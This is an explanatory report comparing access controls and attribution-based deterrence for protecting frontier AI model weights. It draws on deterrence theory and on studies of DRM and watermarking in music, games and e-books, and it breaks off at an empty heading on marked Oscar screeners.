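# Hard Access Controls and Attribution-Based Deterrence for Frontier Model Weights

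## What are access controls and attribution-based deterrence?

Access controls and attribution-based deterrence are two ways to protect the weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model against theft and leaks. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run or modify the model without its developer. A hard access control is a technical or physical barrier meant to stop anyone from taking or copying the weights. Attribution means identifying who leaked, stole or misused something. A developer who relies on it for deterrence accepts that a theft may succeed, but threatens to identify and penalize the thief afterwards. Most of the debate concerns frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable models of their time, because their theft could affect national security as well as the company that paid for them.

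### What a thief gains

A language model has an architecture, which is the fixed layout of its calculations, and weights, which are the numbers used in those calculations. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. The American research organisation RAND (2024) treats the weights as the part most worth guarding, since they embody the data, algorithms and computing power that went into the model. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. The weights of a frontier model are stored in terabytes of files, which a computer can copy like any others.

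A paying customer never receives those files. The customer sends a request over the internet, the developer's servers run the model, and only the answer comes back. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, this arrangement lets the developer update, restrict or withdraw the model and see who is using it for what.

A thief escapes all of this and needs little besides the weights to run the model. RAND names two requirements. One is computing power, whose cost it put in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). The other is the architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the structure of the weights. Anyone who wanted the same abilities without stealing the weights would have to pay for the data and training again. RAND counts one known case, and arguably two, of an irreversible leak of one of the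 best models of its time, citing press reports on Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and on a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

Copying a model's weights does not copy most of the developer's safeguards, because these are separate programs. The filter that screens requests, the log of who asked what and the system that closes an abuser's account all run on the developer's machines. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests, and the effect of this training is in the weights, so a stolen copy will at first refuse them too. But its new holder can train it further on examples of the forbidden behaviour, a process called fine-tuning, until it stops refusing. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes the same weakness in open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Users can bypass the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning the model or by jailbreaking it, which means wording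 a request so that the model answers it anyway, and nobody can recall the weights after release. A stolen model that spreads online is in much the same position.

Model weights are easier to protect because the files are so large. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich, points out that nobody can memorise terabytes of numbers or pass them on in conversation, and that moving so much data out of a building unnoticed is hard. An engineer can, by contrast, remember a model's architecture and take that knowledge elsewhere.

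### Structured access

Under structured access, customers use a model without ever holding a copy of it. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) defined the term as "a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user". The developer sets up this interaction through engineering and often through paperwork, such as vetting applicants. The controls are meant to prevent harmful use, whether or not the user intends harm, and to stop the user from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reproducing the system.

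A model is a file that people can inspect, copy and share, and also a tool that does useful work when the right computer runs it. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file, which allows it to restrict use through rules as well as engineering. For example, a developer that does not want its model to give medical diagnoses can vet customers and turn away those who want it for that purpose, instead of removing medicine from the training data. It can also change the rules later, or withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous.

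Shevlane argues that withholding some of the information about a model cannot block bad uses while allowing good ones. In 2019, Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. This made the model unusable for anyone who could not find replacement code online, but it did not limit what everyone else could do with it. No intermediate level of disclosure would have allowed only the good uses. Information also passes easily from one recipient to the next, and whoever shared it cannot take it back.

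Critics object that structured access concentrates power in the companies that decide who gets in. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access. Whoever sets them, the scheme depends on keeping the weights secure, because anyone who steals a copy can run the model without following those terms. Structured access also leaves open distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the old model's answers without stealing its weights. Shevlane suggests query quotas as a check on distillation.

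### Locks and marks

A car has both kinds of protection. The door lock is a hard access control because it keeps out people without the key. The number plate is a form of attribution-based deterrence because it lets a roadside camera link a speeding offence to the car's owner, who is then fined, although the plate can't physically prevent speeding.

A hard access control for an AI model might be an interface that lets the developer's own staff query the model but not copy its weights. RAND notes that most everyday work on a model does not require free access to the full set of weights, so this restriction need not stop that work. As an example of attribution, a developer might have to give copies of a model to three cloud companies and first make slightly different changes to the weights of each copy. These per-recipient marks are a form of weight watermark, a hidden signal in the weights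 that shows who owns the model. (Watermarks in the text or images that a model produces are a separate technique.) If a copy later appears on a file-sharing site, the mark shows which of the three companies received it. It does not show which employee leaked it or whether an outsider broke in. To find that out, the developer needs other evidence, such as records of who opened the files.

Some measures serve both purposes. Swan's *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, a book review in a security journal, explains deterrence by denial with the example of a parked car and lists cameras among the measures that make a thief look for an easier target. But much of a camera's effect comes from the prospect that the police will recognise the thief on the recording, since a camera does not physically block entry.

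### Denial and punishment

The theory behind access controls and attribution-based deterrence comes from the Cold War. The American political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished two kinds of deterrence in a Princeton University monograph, *Deterrence by denial and punishment* (Snyder, 1959), and developed the distinction in a book two years later. Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it likely to fail, and deterrence by punishment discourages it by threatening retaliation afterwards. Snyder had NATO and the Soviet Union in mind. According to Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, denial meant being able to keep an enemy from taking territory, and punishment meant the threat of nuclear retaliation. Snyder conceded that no absolutely sharp line separates the two.

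Snyder also distinguished deterrence, which works on what an enemy intends to do, from defence, which reduces what the enemy is able to do. Strong access controls on model weights can do both, since they may discourage a thief from trying and may stop one who tries anyway. The threat of punishment can only deter. If someone steals the weights despite the threat, punishing them does not get the weights back.

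Yamashita also draws on the 1959 monograph to compare resistance with punishment. An attacker can be fairly sure of meeting resistance and can estimate the losses it will cause. Punishment threatens much greater damage, but the attacker has more trouble estimating that damage and more reason to doubt it will come, since a government may hold back for fear of retaliation in turn. A company that has traced a theft to a foreign intelligence service faces a milder form of the same problem, because it may still find nobody willing to act.

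In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), the Harvard political scientist Joseph Nye applied these ideas to computer attacks. He defined deterrence as making someone believe that the costs of an act to them will exceed its expected benefit. Theorists came to equate deterrence with punishment in the nuclear age, when defence seemed hopeless. Computer networks shifted the emphasis to denial, because punishment requires attribution, and malicious code, unlike a missile, usually does not show where it came from. Denial is "indifferent to attribution", in Nye's phrase, since a firewall works equally well against an unidentified attacker. Denial also works by wasting the attacker's time and money, even where it does not keep the attacker out for good.

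Nye thinks punishment can still deter attackers. Attribution is a matter of degree, and how much of it a defender needs depends on whom the defender has to convince. A government wants high confidence before it retaliates, but it can draw on spies as well as computer forensics. The public may want evidence that the government would rather keep secret. Attackers can never be sure how much the other side has found out, and that doubt can deter them. Attribution is sometimes wrong, as when many observers blamed Russia for the theft of 76 million addresses from the bank JPMorgan Chase before the US Justice Department identified a criminal gang led by two Israelis and an American. Nye also mentions that a victim can penalize an attacker without identifying them by publishing the attacker's code, which allows everyone to repair the flaw it exploited and so makes an expensive tool useless.

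Nye added two influences to punishment and denial: entanglement and norms. Under entanglement, an attacker may hold back because its own economy depends on the victim's. It may also hold back because violating a norm could damage its reputation. Both influences can restrain a state that trades heavily with its rivals, but entanglement does little to restrain one as isolated as North Korea.

### The attacker's calculation

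Snyder called deterrence "a function of the total cost-gain expectations of the party to be deterred", and for the theft of weights a short formula can express those expectations. An attack is worth trying when

p·V > c + a·S

Here p is the chance that the attack succeeds, V is the value of the prize, c is the cost of trying, a is the chance that someone identifies and punishes the attacker, and S is the harm that punishment does to the attacker. Access controls lower p and raise c, and attribution raises a.

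Suppose a criminal group believes it could sell a stolen set of model weights for $100 million. It expects to spend $5 million on the attempt and estimates a 50 per cent chance of success. It also estimates a 5 per cent chance of being punished, which would cost it the equivalent of $200 million in fines, prison time and lost business. The owner of the weights can respond with stronger access controls, which cut the chance of success to 10 per cent and double the cost of an attempt, or with better attribution, which raises the chance of punishment to 30 per cent.

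| | p | c | a | Expected gain (p·V) | Expected cost (c + a·S) | Worth trying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new measures | 0.5 | $5m | 0.05 | $50m | $15m | Yes |
| Better locks only | 0.1 | $10m | 0.05 | $10m | $20m | No |
| Better tracing only | 0.5 | $5m | 0.30 | $50m | $65m | No |

Either measure is enough by itself. In this example, any chance of punishment above 22.5 per cent is enough to deter, so tracing can work even when it is far from certain.

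The result depends heavily on who is attacking. If the prize is worth $1 billion, as it might be to a government, the expected gain with the old locks rises to $500 million. Even certain punishment would bring the attacker's total cost to only $205 million, so the attack would still go ahead. If no court or sanction can reach the attacker, S is zero and tracing adds no deterrence. The better locks also fail to deter an attack on the billion-dollar prize unless they push p below 2 per cent, which is very hard against a capable state because p starts out high. RAND accordingly grades protection in five security levels by the attacker it can withstand. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) relays that security reviews put both companies at or just below level three on a five-level scale.

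Yamashita quotes a similar, older inequality from the political scientist Alexander George, in which deterrence is likely to succeed when p(C + R) > (1 − p)B, where p is the probability of retaliation, C the aggressor's cost, R the damage the aggressor risks and B the benefit. George's version has a single probability, so the aggressor either suffers retaliation or gets the benefit. A thief can get away with model weights and still go to prison a year later, so success and punishment need separate probabilities.

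They are not fully independent. If a mark in the weights is the only clue, investigators can trace a theft only after it has succeeded and a copy has surfaced, so a cannot be larger than p. The 30 per cent chance of punishment in the last row of the table would then require the owner to catch and punish three out of five successful thieves. A thief who keeps the copy private may never be traced this way. Access records can also expose failed attempts, so they do not impose the same limit on a.

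All the quantities are also the attacker's own estimates. Nye stresses that deterrence is psychological and depends on what each side perceives, and that different parts of a large organisation may judge the same risk differently. An undisclosed lock can still stop a thief who did not expect it, whereas an undisclosed mark cannot discourage the theft, though it may help to convict the thief later.

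### The precedent of copy protection

Publishers of music, games, books and films have faced the choice between access controls and attribution-based deterrence for decades. Their access controls are called digital rights management (DRM), which is software or hardware that restricts how a buyer may copy or use a digital work. For example, DRM can make an e-book open only on the buyer's registered devices. A publisher can instead sell an e-book that opens anywhere and put a code in each copy that identifies the buyer, hoping that few people will upload a file that can be traced to them. Frontier model weights, like these works, are files that cost a great deal to make and almost nothing to copy, and their owners want people to use them without being able to pass them on.

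Some of the techniques also overlap with defences against piracy. For models that must run on a customer's own hardware, such as those in self-driving cars without a reliable connection, Shevlane lists software licence keys and other general anti-piracy defences, as well as encrypted weights that work properly only with a secret key. Shevlane calls the effort "an uphill struggle" because users have so much control over software on their own machines. Sellers of games and films have the same difficulty, because customers must receive a copy of the work to play it.

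## Did digital rights management reduce piracy, and what did it cost buyers?

DRM has rarely stopped people permanently from copying a popular work, but it has sometimes delayed them long enough to protect the seller's income. It has also inconvenienced paying customers. Two detailed studies of its effect on sales seem to conflict. In one, a record company sold more music online after it dropped DRM. In the other, game publishers lost about a fifth of a game's revenue when hackers broke its DRM in the first week.

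### The key in the buyer's device

A seller who uses DRM encrypts the work so that nobody can use it without a secret key. The buyer receives the encrypted file and a licence that sets out the permitted uses, such as playing a song on three computers or running a program for one hour. Software on the buyer's device checks the licence, decrypts the file with the key and plays or runs it.

The weak point of digital rights management is the key, which a film studio has to give to the same customers it wants to restrain because a player needs it to show the film. Two people exchanging encrypted letters, by contrast, trust each other with the key and want to keep it only from outsiders. The studio can only hide the key inside the device, in deliberately confusing code or in a sealed chip, and the device's owner can spend months looking for it.

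Very few buyers have the skill to find the key, but one is enough. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 paper by Biddle, England and two colleagues at Microsoft, based this argument on three assumptions: some users will always get a widely distributed work in a form they can copy, people will copy what interests them, and fast connections link those people. The paper called the resulting networks the darknet, which included file-sharing services as well as friends swapping discs. Once a single buyer puts an unprotected copy into the darknet, everyone else can download it without that skill.

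A short calculation shows why the number of buyers matters so much. If each of n buyers has a small chance q of breaking the lock, and they act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose q, the chance that any one recipient breaks the protection, is one in a million. If the seller gives the work to 50 people, the chance that at least one of them breaks it is 0.005 per cent. With a million buyers it is 63 per cent, and with five million it is above 99 per cent. Biddle and colleagues limited their argument to mass-market works and excluded military, industrial and personal secrets, which few people ever hold.

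A break in copy protection can free one film or every film that uses the same scheme. Biddle and colleagues call a scheme weak if a hacker can "break once, break everywhere", and their main example is the Content Scrambling System (CSS), the encryption on DVDs. Every licensed DVD player contained keys for CSS. In 1999 programmers published DeCSS, a small program that unscrambled the discs without a licensed player. The code spread through websites, newsgroups and printed T-shirts, although the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 had in principle made developing such tools a crime in the United States. Sellers of newer systems can repair them by updating buyers' devices, but the studios had no practical way to update the DVD players already in people's homes.

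DVDs still sold far better than the industry had hoped. Biddle and colleagues also note that hackers broke CSS soon after better compression, larger disks and faster connections had made it practical to share films. Before that, the size of the files had also discouraged copying.

How much a broken DRM scheme hurts the seller depends on how quickly copies spread. Biddle and colleagues argue that even sophisticated DRM would be useless if everyone could get every work instantly, while a weak scheme would work well if people shared only within isolated groups of friends. Lawsuits can slow the spread. American courts ordered the file-sharing service Napster to block copyrighted songs, and its users left as its library shrank.

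Biddle and colleagues also concluded that a vendor would probably earn more by selling songs without protection. A pirated song is free and plays anywhere, so restrictions make the paid version worse than the pirated one. They offered little evidence beyond the example of computer programs that required a dongle, a small plug-in device that proves the user bought the program. Those programs had lost sales to unprotected or hacked versions.

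### Music after the locks came off

Five years later, the record industry ran something close to an experiment on this prediction. In April 2007, EMI became the first of the four major record companies to drop DRM from its whole catalogue. Sony, Universal and Warner did not fully abandon it until April 2009, when they agreed terms with Apple, which then controlled more than 80 per cent of online music sales. For two years, Apple's customers could buy EMI's songs without DRM, while most songs from EMI's rivals still had it. *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail* (Zhang, 2014) used this gap to measure DRM's effect on sales.

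The comparison would be misleading if EMI had dropped DRM because it expected particular albums to start selling well. Barney Wragg, who ran EMI's digital operations, told Zhang that this was not the reason. EMI thought DRM was cumbersome for customers and had never stopped flagrant piracy. The decision surprised the industry so much that many people thought the announcement was an April Fool's joke.

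Zhang drew 900 artists at random from the 4,063 signed to the four companies and collected everything they had released. After Zhang removed albums that came out too late, 5,864 remained, by 634 artists, the oldest from 1975. The sales figures came from Nielsen SoundScan, which records purchases at more than 14,000 American shops and online stores. Ten single-song downloads counted as one album sale.

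The method is known as difference-in-differences:

effect = (EMI after − EMI before) − (other labels after − other labels before)

Subtracting the other labels' change removes the effect of general trends in online music, such as the growth of downloading. Measured against an earlier baseline, EMI's albums were on average about 22 per cent ahead of the others in the quarters before the change and about 32 per cent ahead afterwards, a difference of 10 points. EMI's albums had shown no clear upward trend beforehand. Zhang's main regression, which also accounts for each album's age and CD sales, gives a rise of 10 per cent too. Wragg remembered an increase of about that size.

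The average hides a large difference between hits and obscure albums. Zhang sorted the albums by how many copies they had sold in their first three years:

| Copies sold in first three years | Albums | Change in online sales without DRM |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 million | 346 | −8% (not statistically significant) |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 1,027 | −1% (not statistically significant) |
| Fewer than 100,000 | 1,932 | +24% |
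| Fewer than 25,000 (also counted in the row above) | 1,177 | +30% |

The journal version of *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail*, published two years later, raises the figure for low sellers to 40 per cent and keeps the overall figure at 10 per cent. Zhang detected no gain for top sellers in either version. DRM may still have protected hits, because the margin of error in the 2014 version runs from a fall of about a third to a rise of nearly a quarter.

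Zhang attributes the pattern to discovery. People already know a hit from the radio, but they may never hear an obscure album unless a friend passes them a copy. Zhang tested this on artists such as the soul singer Al Green, who had made albums for both EMI and another major label. The other label's albums still carried DRM, so they had become no easier to use or copy. Yet the low sellers among them sold roughly 20 to 27 per cent more after the change, which suggests that people heard one of the artist's EMI albums and went looking for others. The non-EMI albums that had sold between 100,000 and 1 million copies sold about 19 per cent less, which fits this explanation less well.

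Differences between genres also support the discovery explanation. Online sales of jazz and classical albums, which people seldom pirated, rose 28 per cent. Sales of hip hop and R&B, the most pirated genres, did not change significantly, perhaps because their listeners were already sharing files.

EMI's overall gain was modest. Albums that sold fewer than 50,000 copies in their first three years made up almost half of Zhang's sample but only 2 per cent of its sales, while those that sold more than 1 million made up 69 per cent of sales. Zhang estimated that EMI earned about $8 million extra, but this figure excludes any change in sales of the biggest albums, where a small percentage loss could have cancelled the gain.

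Zhang's data cover only purchases, not piracy. In *Don't think twice, it's all right*, Sinha, Machado and Sellman (2010) built a model around hard-core piracy, meaning piracy by people who would not pay on any terms. They estimated it from two large surveys, with a further check on more than 2,000 college students, and found that dropping DRM could turn some of the other pirates into customers. Suppose a song costs $1, and a student thinks it is worth 80 cents with DRM and $1.10 without. The student will buy only the DRM-free song. Making the DRM unbreakable would not change that, because the song with DRM would still be worth less to the student than its price.

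According to Sinha and colleagues, people would also pay more for music without DRM, and the record companies could have gained further by cutting prices. Survey answers are weaker evidence than purchases, but the model's prediction that removing DRM would increase sales matches Zhang's sales records.

### Games and the first twelve weeks

PC games are the best case for DRM. Many large publishers protect theirs with Denuvo, software that makes it hard to produce a crack, an altered version of a game that runs without a purchase. Denuvo's makers do not promise to prevent cracks forever. Its sales director, Elmar Fischer, says the purpose is to protect a game's initial sales, according to Kaczmarek (2019) in a University of Richmond law journal.

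The economist William Volckmann of the University of North Carolina measured how much those early sales are worth, in a study in the journal *Entertainment Computing*. As heise's *Games* reports, he examined 86 games with Denuvo that publishers released on Steam, the online PC games shop, between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Hackers cracked some of them within days and others much later or not at all. The later the crack, the less it cost:

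| When hackers cracked the game | Loss of total revenue |
|---|---|
| In the first week | about 20% |
| After six weeks | about 5% |
| After twelve weeks | almost nothing |

The six-week figure comes from App2Top, a games-industry news site.

Publishers seldom disclose sales, so Volckmann estimated them. According to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*, he combined the number of new user reviews on Steam with the average number of active players, and used player numbers only for single-player games. People tend to finish a single-player game and move on, so a steady number of players implies a steady supply of new buyers, whereas a multiplayer game can keep the same players for years. Neither measure gives sales in dollars, but Volckmann needed only the relative change. A 19 per cent fall in reviews implies a 19 per cent fall in sales whether one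 buyer in fifty writes a review or one in a hundred. The method fails only if a crack changes how often buyers write reviews or how long they play.

It would also fail if hackers targeted the best-selling games first, because early cracks and high sales would then go together for reasons unrelated to piracy. Volckmann looked for such a pattern and found none. He concluded that a game's characteristics cannot explain its likelihood of being cracked, according to Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly*. The timing of a crack is therefore close to random, so he can treat the gap in sales as the effect of piracy.

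KitGuru reports a loss of about 19 per cent for each week in which a crack is available. If that rate holds steady, the total loss is 19 per cent of the revenue still to come when the crack appears. A 5 per cent loss from a crack that appears after six weeks would then mean that about a quarter of the revenue was still to come, and a loss near zero after twelve weeks would mean that hardly any was. On this reading, piracy still takes the same share of sales in the fourth month, but few people are still buying the game.

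TechSpot reports that Denuvo protected around 15 per cent of total revenue for the average game in the sample. Heise gives the same 15 per cent, with a median of 20, as the shortfall for cracked games in their first twelve weeks. Volckmann advised publishers to remove Denuvo after three months, and TechSpot says publishers including Ubisoft, EA and Square Enix already remove it some months after launch.

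All 86 games had Denuvo, so Volckmann compared games whose protection had been cracked with games whose protection had not. His comparison therefore leaves out sales lost to people who refuse to buy any game with Denuvo. KitGuru takes his results to mean that games without DRM would earn 20 per cent less, but this assumes that an unprotected game sells no better than a cracked one, which Sinha and colleagues give a reason to doubt. The value of Denuvo to a publisher is the revenue it protects, minus its fee and the sales it drives away.

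Volckmann's data end in 2022, when Denuvo usually lasted beyond the twelve weeks. It has since become less reliable. InternetUA's *Система Denuvo тріщить по швах* (2026) reports that hackers cracked six well-known games within a day in early September 2026. Most were old enough for the cracks to cost their publishers little. But the hacker voices38 had taken only a month to crack Capcom's new game *Pragmata*, and someone broke the protection on a new Lego Batman game almost as soon as it went on sale.

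Denuvo's owner, Irdeto, then sued a hacker known as voices38, whose real name it did not know (VGC, *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games*, 2026). Sobiraj's *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an* (2026) reports that Irdeto asked the court to help identify voices38, and that a separate hacking group, DenuvOwO, then announced it was giving up. A member cited the legal action, according to TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026). The prospect of being identified therefore seems to have deterred hackers whom Irdeto had not yet identified. But it came too late to protect the games they had already cracked, and hackers who quit can return under a new name.

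### What DRM cost paying customers

DRM restricts paying customers, while pirates use copies with the DRM already removed. In the worst-known case, the record company Sony BMG sold music CDs in 2005 that installed copy-protection software when a customer played them on a Windows computer. The software hid its files from the computer's owner with a rootkit, a technique criminals use to hide viruses. The programmer Mark Russinovich found it on his own computer and published his analysis that October. Virus writers soon began using Sony BMG's rootkit to hide their own programs, and the company recalled the discs. People who had illegally downloaded ordinary song files from the same albums avoided the software.

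Most often, DRM limited what buyers could do with their purchases. Zhang gives the example of a song bought from Apple's iTunes shop in 2003, which the buyer could put on any iPod in the household but could not easily move to another computer. Music for Microsoft's Zune player did not play on other companies' devices, and customers could lose their purchases if the seller changed its DRM or closed the service. DRM could also block lawful uses, such as making a backup or copying an extract for research.

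PC games have similar restrictions. Kaczmarek points out that people who buy a game on Steam cannot copy or resell it and need Steam's servers to use it. If Steam failed, its users (125 million in 2019) would presumably lose their games. According to Tom's Hardware, players also complain that Denuvo makes games run worse, which publishers usually deny. A Rotterdam School of Management study, summarised in RSM's *Studie*, suggested that games with Denuvo get worse ratings than games without it. Bad ratings show that players resent Denuvo, but they are poor evidence that it slows games down, since some players give a game a low rating simply because it uses Denuvo.

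Sellers can also lock some uses and allow others. In *Are Digital Rights Valuable?*, Oestreicher-Singer and Sundararajan (2006) studied the prices of more than 3,000 e-books whose publishers had each decided which rights to give readers. Every extra right makes the legal copy more useful but may also help pirates. For example, a reader who can print an e-book can also turn it into an unprotected PDF. An e-book was worth more to its seller when it came with rights that improved on a printed book, and less when it came with rights that imitated a printed book but made piracy easier. The evidence is indirect, because Oestreicher-Singer and Sundararajan inferred the threat of piracy from prices and did not observe any copying. Some publishers have replaced the lock with a watermark.

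### Why the music and game results are compatible

Dropping DRM gave EMI's customers a more useful product and pirates an easier source, and Zhang measured the combined effect of both changes. Volckmann measured only the harm from piracy, because cracking a game doesn't change the official version. DRM can therefore reduce piracy losses, as Volckmann found, and still lose a seller more money by driving away customers than it saves.

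Timing also matters, because a twelve-week lock covers almost all of the revenue of a typical game in Volckmann's sample. The albums in Zhang's study had all come out before EMI dropped DRM, some of them decades before, and were still selling, so twelve more weeks of protection would have been worth very little.

DRM on music downloads was also much weaker, because EMI and its rivals sold the same songs on CDs, which anyone with a computer could copy. Biddle and colleagues wrote in 2002 that works under DRM were generally also available without it. A pirate therefore gained little when EMI removed DRM from its downloads. A new PC game with Denuvo has no unprotected edition on sale, so a pirate has to wait for a crack.

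Discovery probably helps game sales less than music sales. A listener can hear an album in under an hour and, if they like it, may buy the artist's others, whereas a game takes much longer and someone who has finished a pirated copy has little reason to buy it. For similar reasons, Zhang warns against applying the music results to books, films and games. Zhang also found no clear gain even for hit albums, so a heavily advertised, well-known game is unlikely to gain much from free copies.

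Biddle and colleagues' prediction about sales therefore holds for little-known music but fails for new games during their first weeks on sale. They had assumed that a free copy would be available almost at once. Where Denuvo delayed that copy for three months, publishers kept revenue they would otherwise have lost.

### Sales and leaks

Neither Zhang nor Volckmann counted pirated copies. Zhang had no piracy data for the period and accepts that piracy may have grown after EMI dropped DRM, even as sales rose. Many people who pirate an album would never have paid for it, so their copies do not reduce sales.

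The same gap affects Volckmann's figures. When hackers crack a game in its thirteenth week, the publisher loses almost no revenue, but from then on anyone in the world can get the game for free. Denuvo has then protected the publisher's revenue but failed completely and permanently to prevent copying. Game publishers can accept this because they care about sales. The owner of a frontier model may mainly fear that a dangerous copy gets out at all, so revenue is a poor guide to how well its access controls have worked.

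## Did watermarks without copy locks reduce piracy?

No published study has shown that watermarks reduce piracy when sellers use them in place of copy locks. Shops in several European countries have sold watermarked e-books without DRM for years, so the approach works as a business. Investigators have also used watermarks to trace particular leaks, most famously to an actor who passed on the preview copies that film studios send to Oscar voters. But Oscar films kept leaking for years after the studios caught him.

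### How a shop marks an e-book

A shop's software adds the mark to each copy when it is sold. In a 2017 interview with Publishers Weekly, the publishing consultant Bill Rosenblatt distinguished marks that anyone can read from codes that only the shop can interpret. The technical publishers O'Reilly and Springer put the buyer's name or email address in the book. Pottermore, which sells the Harry Potter e-books, uses a code. The copyright page shows a user number and the date of purchase, but only Pottermore can connect the number to a customer.

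Other marks are invisible. A shop can hide one in extra spaces or non-printing characters. The German wholesaler Libri adds an invisible mark when it delivers a file and lets buyers copy the file as often as they like, as its *Social DRM* explains.

Some watermarks show the buyer's name, on the theory that people are less likely to pass around a document with their name in it. Bill McCoy of Adobe called this "social DRM" in 2007, according to *New White Paper on E-book Watermarking*, a post on Rosenblatt's blog, Copyright and Technology. A code in place of the name gives the buyer more privacy, but it can discourage only buyers who know about it.

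A pirate can delete a printed name in seconds, so sellers now combine several marks in each file. Rosenblatt argues that a pirate who strips a watermark cannot be sure of having found every mark, whereas one who strips the DRM from a book has a file with no evidence of where it came from. Publishing the marks' hiding places reduces that doubt. According to the piracy news site TorrentFreak, activists calling themselves the Institute for Biblio-Immunology described their attack on BooXtream, a widely used Dutch watermarking system, after Verso Books published an e-book by the internet activist Aaron Swartz.

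### From a leaked file to a penalty

A mark has no effect on a leaker until somebody acts on it. The publisher has to find the leaked copy, read the mark, show that the buyer was responsible and obtain a penalty. The chance of punishment, which was *a* in the formula for the attacker's calculation, is therefore a product:

a = (chance of finding the copy) × (chance of reading the mark) × (chance of proving responsibility) × (chance of a penalty)

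Each chance assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. If the chances are 50, 80, 50 and 50 per cent, *a* is only 10 per cent, even though each step is at least 50 per cent likely to succeed.

E-books are small enough to share by private email, which publishers cannot search. The buyer identified by the watermark may have lent the file to a friend or lost a laptop, or a thief may have bought the book with a stolen card. Even a publisher that knows the buyer's code needs the shop to look up the name. To make that step routine, Dutch publishers agreed in 2013 to give customer data to the anti-piracy group BREIN when marked books turned up on file-sharing networks, Good e-Reader reports. One Dutch bookseller doubted that this was legal.

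Without a watermark, identifying an uploader can take a lawsuit. BREIN wanted to know who had put more than 2,000 e-books on Usenet, a network of discussion groups also used for sharing files. The two Usenet providers closed the accounts but, citing Dutch privacy law, refused to name the customers until a court in Haarlem ordered them to, according to The Register's *Dutch court says BREIN should get e-book uploaders' names* (2016).

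Penalties can be large compared with the price of a book. TorrentFreak's *BREIN Tracks Down and Settles with Usenet Uploaders* describes a later case in which an uploader of pirated books settled with BREIN for €7,200 and agreed to pay €500 for each further upload. Such a threat deters only readers who believe it, but for a reader who expects a 10 per cent chance of punishment, a €7,200 penalty has an expected cost of €720, far more than an ordinary reader gains by uploading a novel.

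### What wide adoption shows

Rosenblatt's 2018 white paper found that watermarks had overtaken DRM in much of Europe, and TeleRead (2018) reproduced its figures. Earlier figures come from Copyright and Technology's *E-Book Watermarking Gains Traction in Europe* and, for the Netherlands, from Good e-Reader. The figures do not always measure the same thing.

| Country | Use of marks around 2013 | Use of marks in the 2018 white paper |
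|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 80% of titles at eLib, a large distributor | 98% of e-books that eLib distributed |
| Netherlands | 62% of e-book publishers | Almost all e-books sold |
| Italy | 42% of e-books | 55% of e-books sold |
| Germany | No figure | Several publishers, including Random House, had replaced DRM with marks |

These publishers evidently stayed in business selling e-books without locks, and they would probably have gone back to DRM if piracy had ruined their sales. But they had reasons to switch that would hold even if watermarks did not reduce piracy. In Germany, as Rosenblatt understands it, publishers and booksellers belong to the same trade association and agreed to drop DRM to resist Amazon, whose DRM ties customers to its Kindle devices. Scientific publishers dislike DRM because it gets in the way of scholarship.

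Even a rise in sales after the switch would be hard to interpret, because dropping DRM can increase sales by itself, as it did for EMI's music. Rosenblatt is confident that watermarks reduce piracy, reasoning that a publisher as shrewd as O'Reilly would not keep using them otherwise. That is weak evidence, since watermarks are cheap and O'Reilly had long opposed DRM. Icontact, the company that makes BooXtream, also sponsored the white paper and had an interest in the answer.

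### The gap in the evidence

People who want evidence for watermarks often cite *Can Private Copyright Protection Be Effective?* (Reimers, 2016). The study used difference-in-differences, as Zhang did for EMI, to measure how anti-piracy protection changed book sales. It found that protection raised e-book sales by more than 14 per cent. Most of the gain came from preventing casual infringement rather than stopping professional pirates. TorrentFreak (2014) reported that an earlier version of the study put the gain at 15.4 per cent and found no effect on other formats.

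Reimers studied a service that searched the internet for pirated copies of books, by file name and title, and had them removed. Rosenblatt pointed out in his Publishers Weekly interview that the study did not cover watermarking. A search by title finds unmarked copies as easily as marked ones, and a website can delete a copy without knowing who bought it. Reimers's result therefore supports searching and removal, but it is not evidence about whether buyers share less when a file carries their name.

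In 2017, Rosenblatt called research on the effect of watermarks "virtually nonexistent." Later research on book piracy has continued to test removal, and no published study appears to have isolated the effect of watermarks. A good test would be to sell the same titles with and without marks, tell buyers which they were getting, and count the copies that leaked. Rosenblatt believes a few publishers have run their own tests of anti-piracy methods and kept the results confidential.

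A 2009 survey commissioned by the Digital Watermarking Alliance, an industry group, asked 994 Americans who shared music, television or films whether watermarks would deter them. WIPO's *Consumer Strategies for Deterring Illegal File-Sharing Using Digital Serial Numbers* (2009) reports that 33 per cent said watermarks would deter them from downloading illegally and 52 per cent said watermarks would deter them from uploading. The larger effect on uploading makes sense, because a watermark identifies the original buyer and not the strangers who download the file.

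But the survey measured only what people said they would do. The Los Angeles Times' *Watermarks, a friendlier DRM?* (2009) likened it to a push poll, a survey whose questions steer people towards an answer. Before answering, participants read an explanation that stressed how little marks would restrict them. Even so, more than half of those who got all their files illegally said they would download at least as much as before, according to the Digital Watermarking Alliance's *Digital Serial Numbers and Piracy Deterrence*. Their most common reason was that they did not download enough to get caught, and the next was that other users would remove the marks.

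### Marked films for Oscar voters

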